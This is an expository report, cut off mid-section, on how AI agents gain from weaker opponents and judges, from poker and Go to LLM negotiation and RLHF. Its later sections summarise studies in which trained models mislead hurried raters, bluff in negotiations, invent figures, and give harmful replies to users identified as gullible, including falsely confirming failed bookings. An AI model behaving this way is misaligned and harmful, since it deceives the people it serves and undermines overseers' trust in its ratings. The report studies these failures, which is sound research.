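| Agent's action | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The agent's Stackelberg value is 0, but it can earn more by playing top for the first half of the match and bottom for the second. The learner soon settles on left. When the agent switches, left quickly loses its small lead. Middle is now the best reply, but it has a large loss from the first half and recovers only at the very end. The learner therefore plays right for most of the second half, and the agent earns 2 per round during that time, or about 1 per round over the whole match.

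This learner has made no mistake by the usual standard, since it earns about 0 in total and no single action would have earned noticeably more over the whole match. But it has a lot of swap regret, because playing middle whenever it played right would have earned it about 1 more in each of those rounds. How much of the agent's reward we attribute to the learner's error therefore depends on which alternatives we compare, and also on what the learner could have known. Braverman and colleagues point out that a buyer who meets high prices after a long run of free items can't tell whether the high prices are the new norm or an anomaly.

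### Games without a single value

The algebra behind the payoff identity works in any game, but its terms lose their meaning when both players can gain. For example, suppose seller A's item costs 6, is worth 10 to the buyer and sells for 8. The worst the buyer can do to the seller is refuse, so the seller can guarantee itself only 0. Its whole profit of 2 would then be counted in the term we called the opponent's regret. But the buyer made no mistake, because it also gained 2 by buying rather than refusing.

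Bargaining also has many equilibria. Suppose the buyer and seller each write down a price and trade only if the prices match. If both write the same price between 6 and 10, neither can gain by writing a different one. The seller might earn 1 at a price of 7 or 3 at a price of 9 without either side making an error, and nothing in the rules makes one of these results the natural baseline.

With three or more players, one player's mistake may benefit a second player instead of a third. An agent that plays its part in an equilibrium also isn't guaranteed its equilibrium payoff, because the others may be playing parts of a different equilibrium.

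An analyst can still choose a baseline to take the place of the value, but the answer will depend on the choice. Here are three baselines for the seller's profit, applied to a price of 8 and to the price of 13 that seller B charged hurried buyers:

| Baseline | Baseline profit | Excess at a price of 8 | Excess at a price of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller can guarantee | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| What a careful buyer would pay (7.80) | 1.80 | 0.20 | 5.20 |
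| What the seller could earn by committing to a price first | 4 | −2 | 3 |

The guaranteed payoff can be calculated without assumptions about the other side, but every gain from trade then counts as a departure from the worst case. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) offers a compromise in which each opponent minimises the agent's payoff with some small probability and otherwise plays a best response. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini let the agent weigh its confidence in a prediction of the opponent's behaviour against the risk it will accept. Both methods require someone to decide how much caution is reasonable.

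The last row of the table uses the Stackelberg value as the baseline. A seller who can commit to a price just under 10 leaves the buyer to choose between a tiny gain and nothing, so this baseline gives the seller almost the whole surplus. At a price of 13, the excess of 3 is exactly what the buyer lost by accepting, so it measures that error well. But a seller who took 3.99 of the surplus of 4 by bluffing would have no excess.

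An agent is also less sure of earning the Stackelberg value when several other players are learning. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the agent earns less than that value, and proves a guarantee based on a different value that lets the learners coordinate their replies. Even with one learner, an agent may struggle to find its best commitment. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which, against some mean-based learners, the number of rounds needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of actions.

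The careful buyer is the most natural baseline for separating competence from exploitation, and a trainer can build one into an environment. But the value is then no longer objective, because the trainer must decide how careful the buyer is and how hard it bargains. If the careful buyer refused to pay more than 7, seller A would appear to gain 1 from its customers' errors instead of 0.20.

### When best responses are too costly to compute

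Even in a two-player zero-sum game, the identity is only useful if someone can calculate its terms. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, compared with roughly 10⁴³ for chess, according to Jeary and Turrini. Burch (2017) explains in *Time and Space* that the algorithms for solving such games need computing resources that grow only polynomially with the size of the game, but this is little help when the game is that large. Developers instead solve a simplified version, for example by treating similar hands as identical, and translate the solution back to the full game. The resulting strategy is itself somewhat exploitable.

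The original form of safe exploitation needs an exact equilibrium strategy. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the agent starts with. The agent can then risk what it has won above that level. This makes the method usable in larger games but weakens its safety guarantee. If the starting strategy could lose 0.10 per round to a perfect opponent, the adapted agent could too. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, likewise argue that the usual standard of safety is too strict for large games, because computational limits leave strategies exploitable even when they aren't designed to exploit anyone.

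An incomplete search for the best response causes a subtler problem, because the identity still balances when the split is wrong. Suppose a tester wants to know how exploitable it is to always play paper, but tries only rock and paper as replies. The worst result the tester finds is a tie, so the strategy appears to have no exploitability, and the opponent who favours rock appears to have a regret of 0.25:

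$$0.25 = 0 - 0 + 0.25$$

The true split is 0 − 1 + 1.25, though the tester's estimates make it look like a riskless profit from someone else's mistake. Both estimates are too low by exactly 1, so the errors cancel and the total doesn't reveal them. A developer who trains a second program to attack the first will make the same error if the attacker never learns to play scissors.

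## What does training against weak opponents reinforce?

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that never plays scissors is as poor for training as it is for testing. An agent that trains against it can settle on playing paper every time, because paper never loses to that opponent. In general, training against a fixed opponent reinforces whatever that opponent fails to exploit, including habits that a better player would exploit heavily.

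### Why the reward doesn't reveal a growing weakness

The payoff identity for two-player zero-sum games implies that an agent training against a fixed opponent can earn more only by reducing its regret, which means moving closer to a best response to that opponent. The agent can become more exploitable itself without lowering its reward.

Even a slight bias in the opponent is enough to cause this. Suppose it plays rock 34% of the time, and paper and scissors 33% each. Paper then earns the agent an average of 0.01 per round, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.01. The update rule keeps making paper a little more likely because the opponent never responds. With enough training, the agent plays almost nothing but paper, and would lose nearly every round to someone who switched to scissors. If the opponent played rock half the time, paper's advantage would be 25 times as large, and the agent would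 reach the same strategy sooner.

A weak opponent also leaves gaps in the agent's experience. A goalkeeping agent that never faces a hard shot gets no reward for learning to stop one. Likewise, an agent gets no reward for avoiding a fault that its human grader never checks for.

An opponent that learns would correct the agent's drift towards paper. Once the agent played paper more often than rock, scissors would win more often than it lost. The opponent would learn to play it more, and the agent's reward for playing paper would fall.

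### A specialist at air hockey

Orsula (2024), in *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for a competition in which two simulated robot arms play each other in 15-minute matches. One agent trained only against the baseline player that the organisers supplied. Another trained by self-play, against a pool of up to 25 frozen players that included earlier versions of itself. A new version joined the pool every 1,000 episodes.

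| Match | Average score |
|---|---|
| Baseline-trained agent v. baseline | 14.5–0.1 |
| Self-play agent v. baseline | 6.1–0.2 |
| Baseline-trained agent v. self-play agent | 0.7–14.3 |

A developer who tested both agents only against the baseline would have chosen the wrong one. The baseline-trained agent scored more than twice as many goals against the baseline as the self-play agent did, but it lost to the self-play agent by almost the same margin as it had beaten the baseline.

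Orsula had hoped that the learning algorithm would prevent this. The algorithm builds a model of the game and trains the agent partly on sequences that the model generates, which might have prepared the agent for unfamiliar styles of play. The result disproved that hypothesis, presumably because the model had learned only from matches against the baseline.

The reward also affects what an agent learns from its opponent's errors. In the default version, the agent gained 2/3 for a goal, lost 1 for conceding one and lost 1/3 for leaving the puck on its own side for more than 15 seconds. Orsula gave no reward when the opponent left the puck too long, because that depended on the opponent's behaviour and could have confused the credit assignment. But goals against a poor defender still counted in full, and most of the reward available from the baseline's errors came from such goals. Orsula also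 found that when goals scored and conceded had equal weight, agents waited near the centre of the table and tried to intercept everything, which made them concede goals, especially against new opponents.

The experiment compares one agent of each kind and doesn't measure how badly a best response would beat the self-play agent. Still, luck in the matches is unlikely to explain a difference this large over hours of play.

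### What changes when the opponent is a copy

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models through self-play, with a single model playing both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. If one side's return is 1, the other's is −1, so the same update makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely. The model can still earn reward from an error, but it also learns to stop making that error, so that source of reward disappears.

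One difficulty is that some seats are better than others, as in Kuhn poker, where moving first is a disadvantage. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the return for each seat in each game and subtracts it before updating the model:

$$A = R - b_{\text{game, seat}}$$

Here R is the return, b is the running average and A is the number that multiplies the update. This correction removes the advantage a player gets from its seat, but not the part of the return that comes from the opponent's mistakes. Without the correction, models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 of the 400 training steps.

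Training on the three games raised a small model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science, from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%, and imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it to 39.7%. SPIRAL also did better than reinforcement learning against fixed opponents from the Mistral and Gemini model families. Those opponents were not necessarily weak, so the comparison suggests that even a fixed opponent that plays well can be a problem.

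These benchmarks measure whether playing games improves reasoning, not whether the resulting player is hard to exploit. The negotiation game is also of limited use for teaching a model to create surplus, because its scoring is zero-sum. Even a deal that benefits both sides produces a winner and a loser, or a draw.

### What self-play can miss

Training an agent only against the latest copy of itself can make it cycle through the same strategies. If the copy favours rock, the agent switches to paper, then to scissors to beat its new copy, and then back to rock. A pool of earlier versions, like Orsula's, makes this less likely because the agent still meets opponents that beat its old strategies.

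But copies of an agent can share a weakness that none of them exploits. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly through self-play, is far stronger than any human. In work that began in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts learned the method and used it themselves.

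KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: this one, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them. Self-play had made KataGo very good at positions that often arise in games between strong copies of itself, but much less reliable in positions that rarely arise in those games.

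Training an attacker against a frozen agent is a practical way to estimate the agent's exploitability when a game is too large to compute an exact best response. A failed attack doesn't prove that the agent has no weakness, because the attacker may never have tried the strategy that would beat it. Ding's 2026 thesis *Reinforcement Learning* extends the study of exploitability to agents for two-player fighting video games.

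### Exploiting weak players without losing to strong ones

An agent can exploit weak opponents and still play well against strong ones if it can tell them apart. AlphaExploitem, the poker program that Murgoci and colleagues tested against the folder, does this by keeping a record of every completed hand against its current opponent. It learned Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, a somewhat larger game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Its training opponents came from three pools:

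- The strongest earlier versions of the agent, chosen by their results against one another.
- Hand-written players with obvious faults, such as raising almost every time or folding almost every time.
- A broader collection of earlier versions, which keep their own records of past hands and can therefore adapt to the agent's habits.

The agent wins more by looking for faults in the hand-written players, but loses when it assumes faults that the strong versions don't have. Without the record, it would have to start every hand the same way against both and could only settle on a compromise. With the record, it can bet freely against the folder and stay careful against a strong player.

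Murgoci and colleagues tested the agent against the hand-written players from its training and against others it had not played before. They repeated the tests with the same trained agent after hiding the record from it. The table gives average winnings per hand in big blinds, the standard unit of betting. The last column gives the winnings of a best response to each opponent, averaged across opponents.

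| Opponents | With record | Record hidden | Equilibrium strategy | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, familiar | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, familiar | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Hiding the record cut the winnings by more than half in every case. A version that could not use the record also took a smaller share of the available winnings, even though it was trained against the same varied opponents.

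A good part of AlphaExploitem's ability to exploit opponents carries over to new ones, but some of it is specific to the faults it met in training. Murgoci and colleagues conclude that it exploits new opponents as well as familiar ones, which seems too generous given their figures. In Leduc hold'em, it won slightly more from the new players, but a best response would also have won more from them. It took 72% of what a best response would have won from the familiar players and 60% from the new ones. In Kuhn poker, this share fell from over 90% to about half.

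Against an equilibrium strategy at Leduc hold'em, AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even, which is the best possible average result when players take turns in each seat. This is encouraging, but many errors lose nothing against an equilibrium strategy, in poker as in rock-paper-scissors. For example, two of the hand-written Kuhn players break even against the equilibrium strategy, although a best response would win 0.25 per hand from either. One always bluffs with a jack and calls with a queen, and the other never bets or calls without a king.

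AlphaExploitem could therefore have a large weakness that this test didn't detect. To look for one, somebody would have to train an attacker against it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. The attacker could play badly until AlphaExploitem adapted, then change strategy. One of the new Kuhn opponents alternates between reckless and timid play, but it switches every 50 hands regardless of what AlphaExploitem does. Ganzfried and Sandholm's method also lets an agent risk only what its opponent has already given away, and AlphaExploitem has no such limit.

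The results show that a reward for exploiting weak play doesn't necessarily ruin an agent's play against a strong opponent, but not that the agent is safe against an opponent that sets out to exploit it.

### Language models that learned to negotiate

In negotiation, a trained agent can earn more by closing deals that would otherwise have failed, or by taking a larger share of deals that would have closed anyway. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trains a buyer against one fixed seller, played by the same language model the buyer started from. The buyer's reward is the fraction of the available surplus that it keeps, with 0 for no deal and −1 for offering more than its budget. The environment stops the seller from selling below cost, so the buyer can't profit from that error, but it can still profit when the seller concedes too easily.

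The researchers then tested the buyer on new products, with both the training seller and a seller it had never met, played by GPT-5.4:

| Buyer | Deals with training seller | Buyer's reward | Deals with GPT-5.4 seller | Buyer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73% | 0.01 | 61% | −0.27 |
| After training | 92% | 0.77 | 75% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 0.40 | 91% | 0.18 |

The trained buyer did better than GPT-5.4 against both sellers, so it had learned more than the habits of its training partner. Part of its improvement was plain competence at staying within its budget. Before training, it broke its budget in 32% of negotiations with the GPT-5.4 seller and 10% of those with the training seller, and afterwards it almost never did. Excluding the penalties for breaking the budget, its reward rose by about 0.65 with the training seller and 0.36 with GPT-5.4, so a little over half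 of the gain from bargaining carried over to the GPT-5.4 seller.

Surplus also grew, but the buyer's share grew much more. If we count the surplus available on each product as 1, the buyer and the training seller together realised about 0.73 per negotiation before training and 0.92 after, because more deals closed. The seller's part fell from about 0.56 to 0.15. With the GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer took a larger share of a smaller total than GPT-5.4 did as buyer. It closed 75% of deals, compared with GPT-5.4's 91%, so buyer and seller together realised about a sixth less surplus.

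In one negotiation, over a bottle of cologne, the buyer's gain from training came entirely from the seller. The buyer could spend $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24, so any sale would create a surplus of $32.76. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and quickly went up to its limit, which left it with none of the surplus. The trained buyer opened at $10 and closed at $30, keeping $26, after falsely telling the seller that it could go no higher than $30. The reward depended only on the price and the budget, so it did not penalize the bluff.

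Bergemann and colleagues report the deal rate and the share of surplus separately, which helps show when a negotiator wins a larger share but earns less overall. Before reinforcement learning, their models learned to imitate negotiations that a stronger model had held with itself. When the larger of their two models played the seller against GPT-4.1, this imitation training reduced its deal rate from 97.3% to 49.3% in cases where a good deal existed. The model kept a larger share of each deal, though no more than about 68%, but holding out for better terms left both sides worse off. Its own earnings fell from 0.38 of the available surplus per negotiation to at most 0.34.

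Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then raised the deal rate to 99.0% and returned the seller's share to 40.2%, almost exactly where it had started. Against o3-mini, which the model had not trained with, the deal rate similarly fell from 94.5% to 41.0% and then recovered to 95.5%. The results give little evidence that the model had learned to exploit GPT-4.1 in particular. It had not become a much better negotiator either, since most measures against both opponents ended within two percentage points of where they began.

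A trained seller can increase the surplus by choosing the right buyer. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a seller three buyers with different hidden budgets and seven messages to divide among them. The buyers came from the earlier buyer-training project, so they already bargained hard. Training raised the seller's deal rate from 36% to 83%, and the share of its deals made with the highest-budget buyer from 57% to 99.5%.

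In one case, an item cost the seller $18.75, and the three buyers could pay up to $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37. A sale to the middle buyer would have created a surplus of $7.08. The trained seller found the buyer with the largest budget and sold for $32.50. This created a surplus of $19.62, of which the seller kept $13.75 and the buyer $5.87. Finding that buyer counts as competence under every test in this report, because it left more for both parties to divide. But the seller had also falsely told another buyer that it could not go below $34.99, and its reward didn't distinguish the search from the bluff.

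The seller's advantage narrowed when Liu, Chen and colleagues changed the market to one with five buyers, a wider range of budgets and no control over opening offers. The seller earned a reward of 0.54, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.1. It sold to the highest-budget buyer in 71% of its deals, compared with GPT-5.1's 47%, but closed only 71% of negotiations, compared with 95%. Matching the item to a higher-budget buyer adds to the surplus, but missed deals reduce it, so the higher reward doesn't establish that the buyers and seller did better as a group. The buyers were also versions from the same training run as those the seller had practised on, so this is a weak test of how it would perform with unfamiliar buyers.

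## What is learned when the weak side is a human judge or customer?

The negotiating models described so far earned rewards set by a formula, and the other party affected those rewards only through the deals it accepted. Many language models instead get their reward from a person's opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model trains to score well with the reward model. Developers can also base rewards on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, or on the choices of customers who read an advertisement.

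When a model is trained on people's opinions of its answers, the person giving the opinion is a counterparty. They usually want a good answer, as the developer does, but the model gets the same reward for a wrong answer they approve as for a right one. Their mistakes are also harder to find than a hurried buyer's, because a misled rater reports being satisfied and that report is the only signal the training process receives.

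If somebody can check the answers independently, approval splits exactly:

$$\text{approved} = \text{correct} + \underbrace{\text{wrong but approved} - \text{correct but rejected}}_{\text{judge's errors}}$$

Each term is a share of all answers. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are correct, and the rater approves 40 of those and 20 of the wrong ones. Approval is 60%, which is the 50% that are correct, plus the 20% that are wrong but approved, minus the 10% that are correct but rejected. A model can raise approval by being right more often, by getting the rater to approve more wrong answers, or by explaining its correct answers more clearly so that the rater rejects fewer of them. Most people would count clearer explanation as competence too.

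### Raters in a hurry

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, chose two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already established the right answer. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average). Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each.

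The rewards used in training imitated imperfect judges. For reading, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had found that people who check programs write only 2.4 simple tests on average.

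Wen and colleagues then asked people to judge the model's answers from before and after training, using 250 questions per task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points of all answers. The first two columns are the study's figures. The last two are calculated from the equation above, assuming correctness stayed the same, which is close to what the study found. Each percentage point of change in correctness would shift them by half a point.

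| Task and training reward | Approval | Judges' errors | Wrong but approved | Correct but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | +7.4 | about +8 | about −1 |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | +15.6 | about +11 | about +5 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | +14.4 | about +14 | about 0 |

Almost none of the extra approval came from better answers. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, judges accepted 47.9% of its wrong programs after training, up from 29.6% before. On reading questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the Chatbot Arena reward and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the other reward.

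The judges' written reasons help explain why. The trained programming model used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges found its code hard to follow and relied on their own tests. One faulty program passed all four of its judge's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more convincing and its arguments contradicted themselves less often.

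Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, they were correct more often and their wrong answers misled judges far less often.

The time limit matters, though. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. With only three minutes, a judge had to depend heavily on the model's argument. The study used only one time limit per task, so we can't tell how many of these errors a longer one would have prevented. Any that it would have prevented are more the fault of whoever set the limit than of the judge.

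### When the model cannot be right

The reading result has a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that, they estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The model therefore had little chance of finding the right answer. The reward model had no good way to recognise one either, because it received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

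They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages for both the model and the reward model, using a newer model and having it reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than guessing. But correctness no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new instructions must also have made some difference.

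This considerably weakens the reading result as evidence about ordinary training. If a model can't earn more by being right, any increase in its reward must come from the judge's errors. Once the model could find the right answers, it learned to give them. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human judging, so the 28% of answers that were still wrong may have become more persuasive.

They also didn't rerun the programming experiment. Its training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. This fault was milder, so the programming result is the better evidence, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

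According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team considers the missing information a realistic feature of human evaluation. That seems fair for the judge, since many raters don't read the source. It is less convincing for the model, because people who ask a chatbot about a document normally give it the document.

### Picking out the users who can be misled

A model in RLHF usually has no information about the person who will rate its output, so it can learn to exploit only the weaknesses that raters share. Users reveal much more about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what a model does with that information.

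They began with an 8-billion-parameter model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The model then trained to write more replies like the former and fewer like the latter. There were four settings:

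- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as gambling, and the model learned to encourage it.
- In a booking service, the booking software always failed, but users couldn't see the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of it.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
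- In political chats, the model learned to agree with users' views, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Its link to the judge's error is clearest in the booking service, where no booking ever went through, so the model couldn't raise its ratings by completing the task. It could have earned some reward by explaining the failure politely, but any reward for claiming success depended on the user not seeing the error message.

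All the therapy users in that first experiment rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits, which is implausible. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users into two groups. "Gameable" users, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, still rewarded encouragement. The others, whose descriptions implied independence, rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

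Even if only 2% of users are gameable, a model that can identify them is rewarded for giving them harmful replies. Suppose a harmful reply earns 3 points more than a good one from a gameable user and 3 points less from anyone else. A model that gave everyone harmful replies would lose an average of 2.88 points per conversation, but one that gave them only to gameable users would gain 0.06. Careful users' ratings don't discourage this, because those users still get good replies. A developer watching the average rating would see a slight improvement.

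The model doesn't need to be told which users are gullible. In one follow-up, the descriptions differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to harm the gameable users even faster than before. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

In another follow-up, both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to work out during the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. Half of the users in these follow-ups were gameable. If only 2% had been, the same rates would have meant about 13 harmful conversations with other users for each one with a gameable user, and the model would probably have lost reward overall. Targeting a very small group therefore seems to require clear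 signs of who belongs to it, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has more of these signs.

The researchers chose the users' weaknesses, and they acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic. Real booking software doesn't always fail, and real people who take up a harmful habit don't reliably enjoy it. The experiment shows that if some users reward harmful replies and the model can recognise those users, training on their ratings can teach it to treat them badly. It can't show how many real users would reward such replies. Williams and colleagues also found harmful behaviour in a second model family, including a version with 27 billion parameters.

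### Remedies and tests that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks.

They also had another language model screen out harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings. In the booking service, it stopped the trained model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but that model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The screening model could see the error messages, and its instructions described hiding them as deception, but it missed many of these subtler replies.

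Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change, even when every user in training had been gameable. When only 2% had been, the trained model scored the same as the original. We would expect this if the harmful behaviour appears only with certain users, since the tests don't include them. To find it, a developer would have to inspect replies to the kinds of people who appeared in training.

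Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. They adapted a method that had been almost perfect at recognising faulty code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. Finding planted faults is therefore weak evidence that a method will find faults that a model learned from its judges.

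### Winning over customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen and Llama, to win over audiences with sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote competing versions. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty readers with personalities taken from fictional characters. These readers chose between the versions, and the model trained on the one most of them preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

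The models had instructions to stay faithful to the facts. GPT-4o then checked 1,024 outputs per task for several kinds of misconduct. The table shows some of the results for text feedback. The win rate is against the same model before training, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and misconduct | Model | Win rate | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
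| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, added figures | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, added figures | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, added figures | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, added figures | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misconduct usually rose with the win rate, but it can't account for most of the gain in sales. Even if all of Llama's flagged pitches had won, its other pitches must have won nearly 55% of the time. When Qwen trained only on the winning pitches, its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its win rate barely changed.

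The evidence that deception increased is also uneven. The study's abstract reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 pitches to about 27. GPT-4o made three passes over the pitches, and in two of them it flagged the same number before and after training. (The abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain comes from training without text feedback, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.)

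Qwen's social media posts are much stronger evidence. The number of posts with added figures rose from about 17 to 49, and all three passes agreed closely. In one post, the model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. But the number of Llama's posts with added figures fell from about 80 to 57.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again won more often. On average, misrepresentation and populist language rose again, but added figures in campaign speeches did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. What the models learned therefore depended partly on who was judging. The checks were crude, because they counted any figure missing from the source as disinformation, even a harmless one, and phrases such as "fight for the people" as populism.

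A pitch that passed the check was not necessarily better work. Competing pitches described the same product, so a careful customer who looked it up would have had no reason to prefer either. A clear pitch can help people decide whether to buy, but these customers had to choose one of the pitches. The win rate therefore mostly measures persuasion, and the part that reflects better work could be close to zero even where nobody lied.

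The persuasion worked on people in a test with 38 participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). El and Zou treated these choices as independent although each participant made about 25, so the evidence is weaker than their statistical test implies. Participants compared only the two pitches, so they had little chance of noticing an invented detail. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product listing did not mention silicone.

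### Real users and current training

Evidence from real conversations suggests that some people reward replies that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, looking for exchanges that risked distorting users' beliefs or leading them to judgements or actions that didn't reflect their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations where these risks were greater.

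That is much rarer than the 2% in the simulated experiment, but a popular chatbot has enough conversations for training to find a pattern in rare cases. The study doesn't show that ratings caused the behaviour. People who ask for reassurance may also be generous raters, whatever the chatbot tells them.

User ratings seem to have contributed to at least one well-known case of flattery by a model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about the experiment with hurried raters, but they accept that optimising for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people.

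Current training differs from all three experiments. The leading models are far more capable, which makes them better at finding right answers but probably also better at persuasion, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger. Developers also train heavily on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can score. This removes the hurried rater, but a model can still exploit an incomplete set of tests. The programming reward in the 2024 experiment was already automatic, and the model learned to pass simple tests with programs that didn't work.

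Advice, writing and sales have no answer key, so training for them still depends on people's opinions, which may change. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that users in the Claude study approved of the worrying conversations at the time, but that this pattern reversed in some cases. A thumbs-up collected during the chat would record only the first reaction.

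## When a stronger AI agent bargains with a weaker one, where does its gain come from?

People can lose from a bargain that an AI agent makes for them. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a market that Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, ran among its own staff in December 2025. AI agents traded employees' belongings, and some employees had a stronger agent than others without knowing it. Nobody trained the agents on the results, so the experiment measures what a finished model gains from facing a weaker one.

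### Four markets for the same goods

Sixty-nine employees took part, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

Anthropic ran four such markets in parallel, with the same participants and goods. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants later exchanged the goods its agents had traded. Participants learned which market was real only after answering a survey about all four.

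Opus and Haiku were assigned at random in the mixed markets, so differences in results are good evidence about the models. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per user | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
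| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

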